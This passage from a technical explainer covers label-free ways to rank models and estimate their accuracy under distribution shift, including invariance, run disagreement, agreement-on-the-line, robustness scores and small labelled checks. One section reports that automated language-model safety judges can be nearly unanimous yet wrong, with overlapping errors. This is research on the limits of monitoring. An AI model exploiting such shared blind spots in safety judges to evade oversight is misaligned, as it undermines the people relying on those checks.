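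The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that a method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A τ of 0.72 means about 86% of pairs are in the right order. The last column gives the average error of the accuracy estimates made from each method's score. The invariance figures use a random mix of standard edits for images. For text, some of the words are corrupted and another model reconstructs them.

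| Models and test data | τ, invariance | τ, confidence | Error of accuracy estimates in points: invariance, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, ordinary shifts | 0.72 | 0.69 | 11.9, 12.0 |
| ImageNet models, ImageNet-A | 0.59 | 0.19 | 31.2, 32.9 |
| Small photographs | 0.77 | 0.54 | 3.1, 3.7 |
| Digits | 0.64 | 0.68 | 5.3, 6.2 |
| Reviews, small convolutional networks | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.9, 2.5 |
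| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.3, 2.3 |
| Inference, small convolutional networks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.1, 2.5 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.2, 2.1 |

Invariance usually ranked the models better than confidence did. Its largest lead was on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong. Ng and colleagues suggest that pretraining already makes RoBERTa, a language model, less sensitive to changes that preserve meaning. But the text rows compare only models of one design. When they ranked convolutional networks and RoBERTa models together, confidence did better, with a τ of 0.66 against 0.59 on reviews and 0.64 against 0.30 on inference. The invariance ranking is therefore less reliable for choosing between different kinds of model.

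The transformation also has to preserve the label. On digits, erasing a patch gave a τ of −0.14, and flipping and cropping gave −0.32, so the more stable models tended to be less accurate. These edits can make a digit unreadable. Ng and colleagues found that the edits that failed also made the models' output probabilities much more evenly spread, a warning sign that can be checked without labels. Even one altered version per input gave nearly the same ranking as 100.

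The relation between stability and accuracy can weaken with distance from the training data. In an artificial task, small networks trained on points near one pole of a sphere were tested progressively farther away. The correlation fell to about zero at 45 degrees and was negative at the opposite pole. The confidence method failed in almost the same way. Results on real text were mixed. On reviews of medicines, τ was still 0.82 for RoBERTa models trained on reviews of other products. On inference from clinical notes, it was 0.46 for RoBERTa but only 0.08 for the convolutional networks, little better than a random ranking.

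### Ranking, estimating and flagging

A stability score can be used to rank models, estimate a model's error, or flag individual predictions that are likely to be wrong. Success at one does not imply success at the others. Suppose three models have invariance scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40% in a new domain. The scores rank the models correctly. But if models with these scores were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate in the original domain, using that relation to estimate accuracy in the new one would give values 30 points too high. The scores could also fail to flag errors, because each model might be wrong as often on its stable predictions as on its unstable ones.

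The ImageNet-A row is a real example. Ranking models by invariance put about 79% of pairs in the right order, but the accuracy estimates were off by 31 points on average.

Even the accurate estimates in the other rows would be hard to reproduce without labels. Ng and colleagues describe estimating accuracy from invariance with a straight line fitted to other models, using those models' true accuracy in the new domain. A hospital with no labels cannot fit that line. It could use a line fitted in another domain, but would then have to assume that the relation between invariance and accuracy is the same in both.

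### Disagreement between two training runs

Another approach compares two models on the same unchanged inputs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only random choices such as the starting weights, and measured how often the two copies disagreed on unlabelled test images. By the earlier inequality, this disagreement can be anywhere from zero to twice the copies' label error, but in practice it was close to the error. On three standard image collections, label error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so a disagreement of 10% typically corresponded to an error of 10% to 13%.

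Jiang and colleagues prove that the two are equal on average if the collection of possible training runs is calibrated, which means that the share of runs choosing a label matches how often that label is correct. Take a group of images on which 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Two random runs disagree with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

If the runs are calibrated, 70% of these images show cats and 30% show dogs, so the chance that a random run is wrong is the same sum, 42%. If only half of the images show cats, the error rises to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50%, but the disagreement stays at 42%.

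Nothing guarantees calibration in a new domain. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the equality held approximately for pretrained networks in 9 of the 12 shifts. It failed from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that the argument is circular. The theorem bounds the gap between disagreement and label error, but using the bound requires knowing how well calibrated the runs are on the new data, and measuring that takes labels. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration got worse as the runs disagreed more, even on data from the original domain, so the estimate is least trustworthy when it indicates high error. Jiang and colleagues added the point about circularity to the final version of their paper.

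### Agreement among many models

Effective robustness is measured against a fitted line relating models' accuracy in the original domain to their accuracy in the new one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on a scale similar to log-odds, agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line. Fitting the agreement line takes no labels from the new domain, so a tester can use it to predict a model's accuracy there from its known accuracy in the original domain, without assuming that agreement equals accuracy.

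For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line predicts 88.3% accuracy for a network that scores 95% on clear images. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 87.4%.

The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points. Its second column gives r² for the agreement line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The estimates in the third column come from a refined version of the method that also accounts for each model's agreement with the others.

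| New data | Fit of the agreement line | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Agreement itself as the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a new version of CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

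The method's main advantage is that the tester can see the poor fit in the last two rows without labels. In the experiments, a poor fit for agreement went with a poor fit for accuracy, and the estimates were then off by about 5 points. The tissue images are close to the hospital's problem, and for them the check correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable.

That warning rests on observed regularities, and Baek and colleagues do not claim that they always hold. The two lines matched for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. A good fit over a whole test set can also hide groups of inputs on which the relation reverses, as the work on spurious correlations showed. The method needs several models, but these can be saved versions from a single training run, which gave only slightly worse estimates, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1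 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Altering the model instead of the input

To flag individual predictions, *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) measures how much the model could be altered before a given prediction changes. This is the amount of model error the prediction could withstand, regardless of how much error the model actually has. Many existing methods instead try to measure how uncertain a prediction is, which is difficult when the new data differ from the training data in unknown ways.

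Their method applies to classifiers that learn a probability for every combination of label and input. Suppose the model gives the observed input together with the label "ill" a probability of 0.10, and the same input with "healthy" 0.04. One way to alter the model is to mix in a share ε of some other probability distribution. In the worst case, all of that share goes to "healthy", and the prediction changes when

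0.04(1 − ε) + ε = 0.10(1 − ε),

which gives ε = 0.057. A prediction with a larger ε is more robust.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend the idea to any classifier that outputs a probability for each label. If p1 is the highest probability and p2 the second highest, their score is

(p1 − p2)/p1.

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.5. The prediction stays the same if altering the model changes the odds between each pair of outcomes by less than a factor of 2.

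They warn that the score may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the model first. This is because the formula uses only the model's own probabilities. With only two labels, p2 is 1 − p1 and the score equals 2 − 1/p1, so it ranks predictions in the same order as ordinary confidence. It can add information only with three or more labels.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

To test whether such a score identifies bad predictions, researchers sort the predictions by score, reject the lowest-scoring ones, and compute the accuracy of the rest. Suppose a model makes ten predictions. From least to most robust, they are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right and right.

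| Share rejected | Predictions kept | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 40% | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 100% |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share of predictions rejected. Rejecting at random would leave accuracy at about 60% on average, so this score is informative. The dip at 60% comes from the eighth prediction, which is robust but wrong. Drawing the curve requires true labels, but once a tester trusts the score, they can use it to reject predictions without labels.

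Detavernier and De Bock (2025) used artificial data so that they could control the shift between training and test data. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on 25 to 100 examples. With little data or a large shift, robustness gave better curves than five measures of uncertainty, and it was competitive in easier conditions. This supports the idea that robustness can remain useful under a shift, but only for one simple model and one artificial task.

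The advantage was less clear on 11 real datasets, where *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compared three robustness scores with six uncertainty scores, without introducing a shift. The table shows the average accuracy of the remaining predictions for generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one probability distribution.

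| Score used to reject predictions | 10% rejected | 25% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (the best of the three overall) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Disagreement among retrained forests | 83.7% | 85.7% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Spread of one forest's probabilities | 83.8% | 85.3% | 84.2% | 81.4% |

When Detavernier and De Bock chose which predictions to reject by how evenly a single forest spread its probabilities, rejecting 90% left the rest less accurate than rejecting 10%. Robustness avoided this problem, and so did disagreement among forests retrained on resampled data. They do not name a best score because the ranking of the scores depended on the model and the share of predictions rejected. The practical advantage of robustness is that it requires no retraining.

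Lassance and De Bock also used their score to choose between two models for each input, switching to the generally less accurate one when its prediction was much more robust. One version of this rule beat the single best model on 11 of 15 datasets, but always by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Errors that models share

All these methods can miss an error that is stable or that several models share. If models from two training runs learn the same misleading shortcut, they agree on the wrong answer, and small changes to the input or the model may not change that answer. Individual language-model judges can also be consistently wrong, as the order tests showed, and adding more judges does not necessarily help.

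*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares human labels with the verdicts of four automatic safety judges, which decide whether a language model's response is harmful. The paper scores agreement among the judges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous verdict, and a three-to-one split scores only 0.19. Agreement did not reliably imply correctness. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

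Their mistakes also overlapped, and a majority vote cannot correct mistakes that most of the judges share. One judge was right on 54% of all responses, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the two figures would have been about the same.

The test was harder than everyday use because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. The judges may therefore be much more accurate on ordinary responses. But people tend to use agreement as a substitute for labels in difficult cases like these, which take a lot of work to check.

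### Checking with a small labelled sample

Ng and colleagues advise practitioners to verify their estimates on a labelled test set. Even a small test set can reveal a large error in the estimate. Suppose a practitioner uses a stability measure to estimate 80% accuracy in the new domain, and an expert then labels 100 randomly chosen inputs. If the model is right on 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%, which excludes 80%. Confirming an accuracy of 80% to within 2 percentage points would take about 1,500 labels.

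The sample has to include stable predictions. It is tempting to label only the unstable ones, since they seem most likely to be wrong, but that cannot reveal stable errors. In the example at the start of this section, 60% of predictions in the new domain were stable, and the original error rates implied a label error of 26%. Suppose an expert labels 50 random inputs from each group and finds 15 errors among the stable predictions and 25 among the unstable ones. The estimated label error is

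0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%,

with a margin of about 9 points. That is enough to reject the 26%, and the 15 errors locate the problem in the stable predictions. Finding no errors among the 50 would not prove that stable predictions are always right, because their true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Choosing between two models can take fewer labels. When the models give the same answer for an input, they are both right or both wrong, so that input doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If two models disagree on 200 of 10,000 scans, labelling those 200 gives the exact difference in accuracy across all 10,000. Measuring either model's accuracy also requires labels for some of the scans on which they agree.
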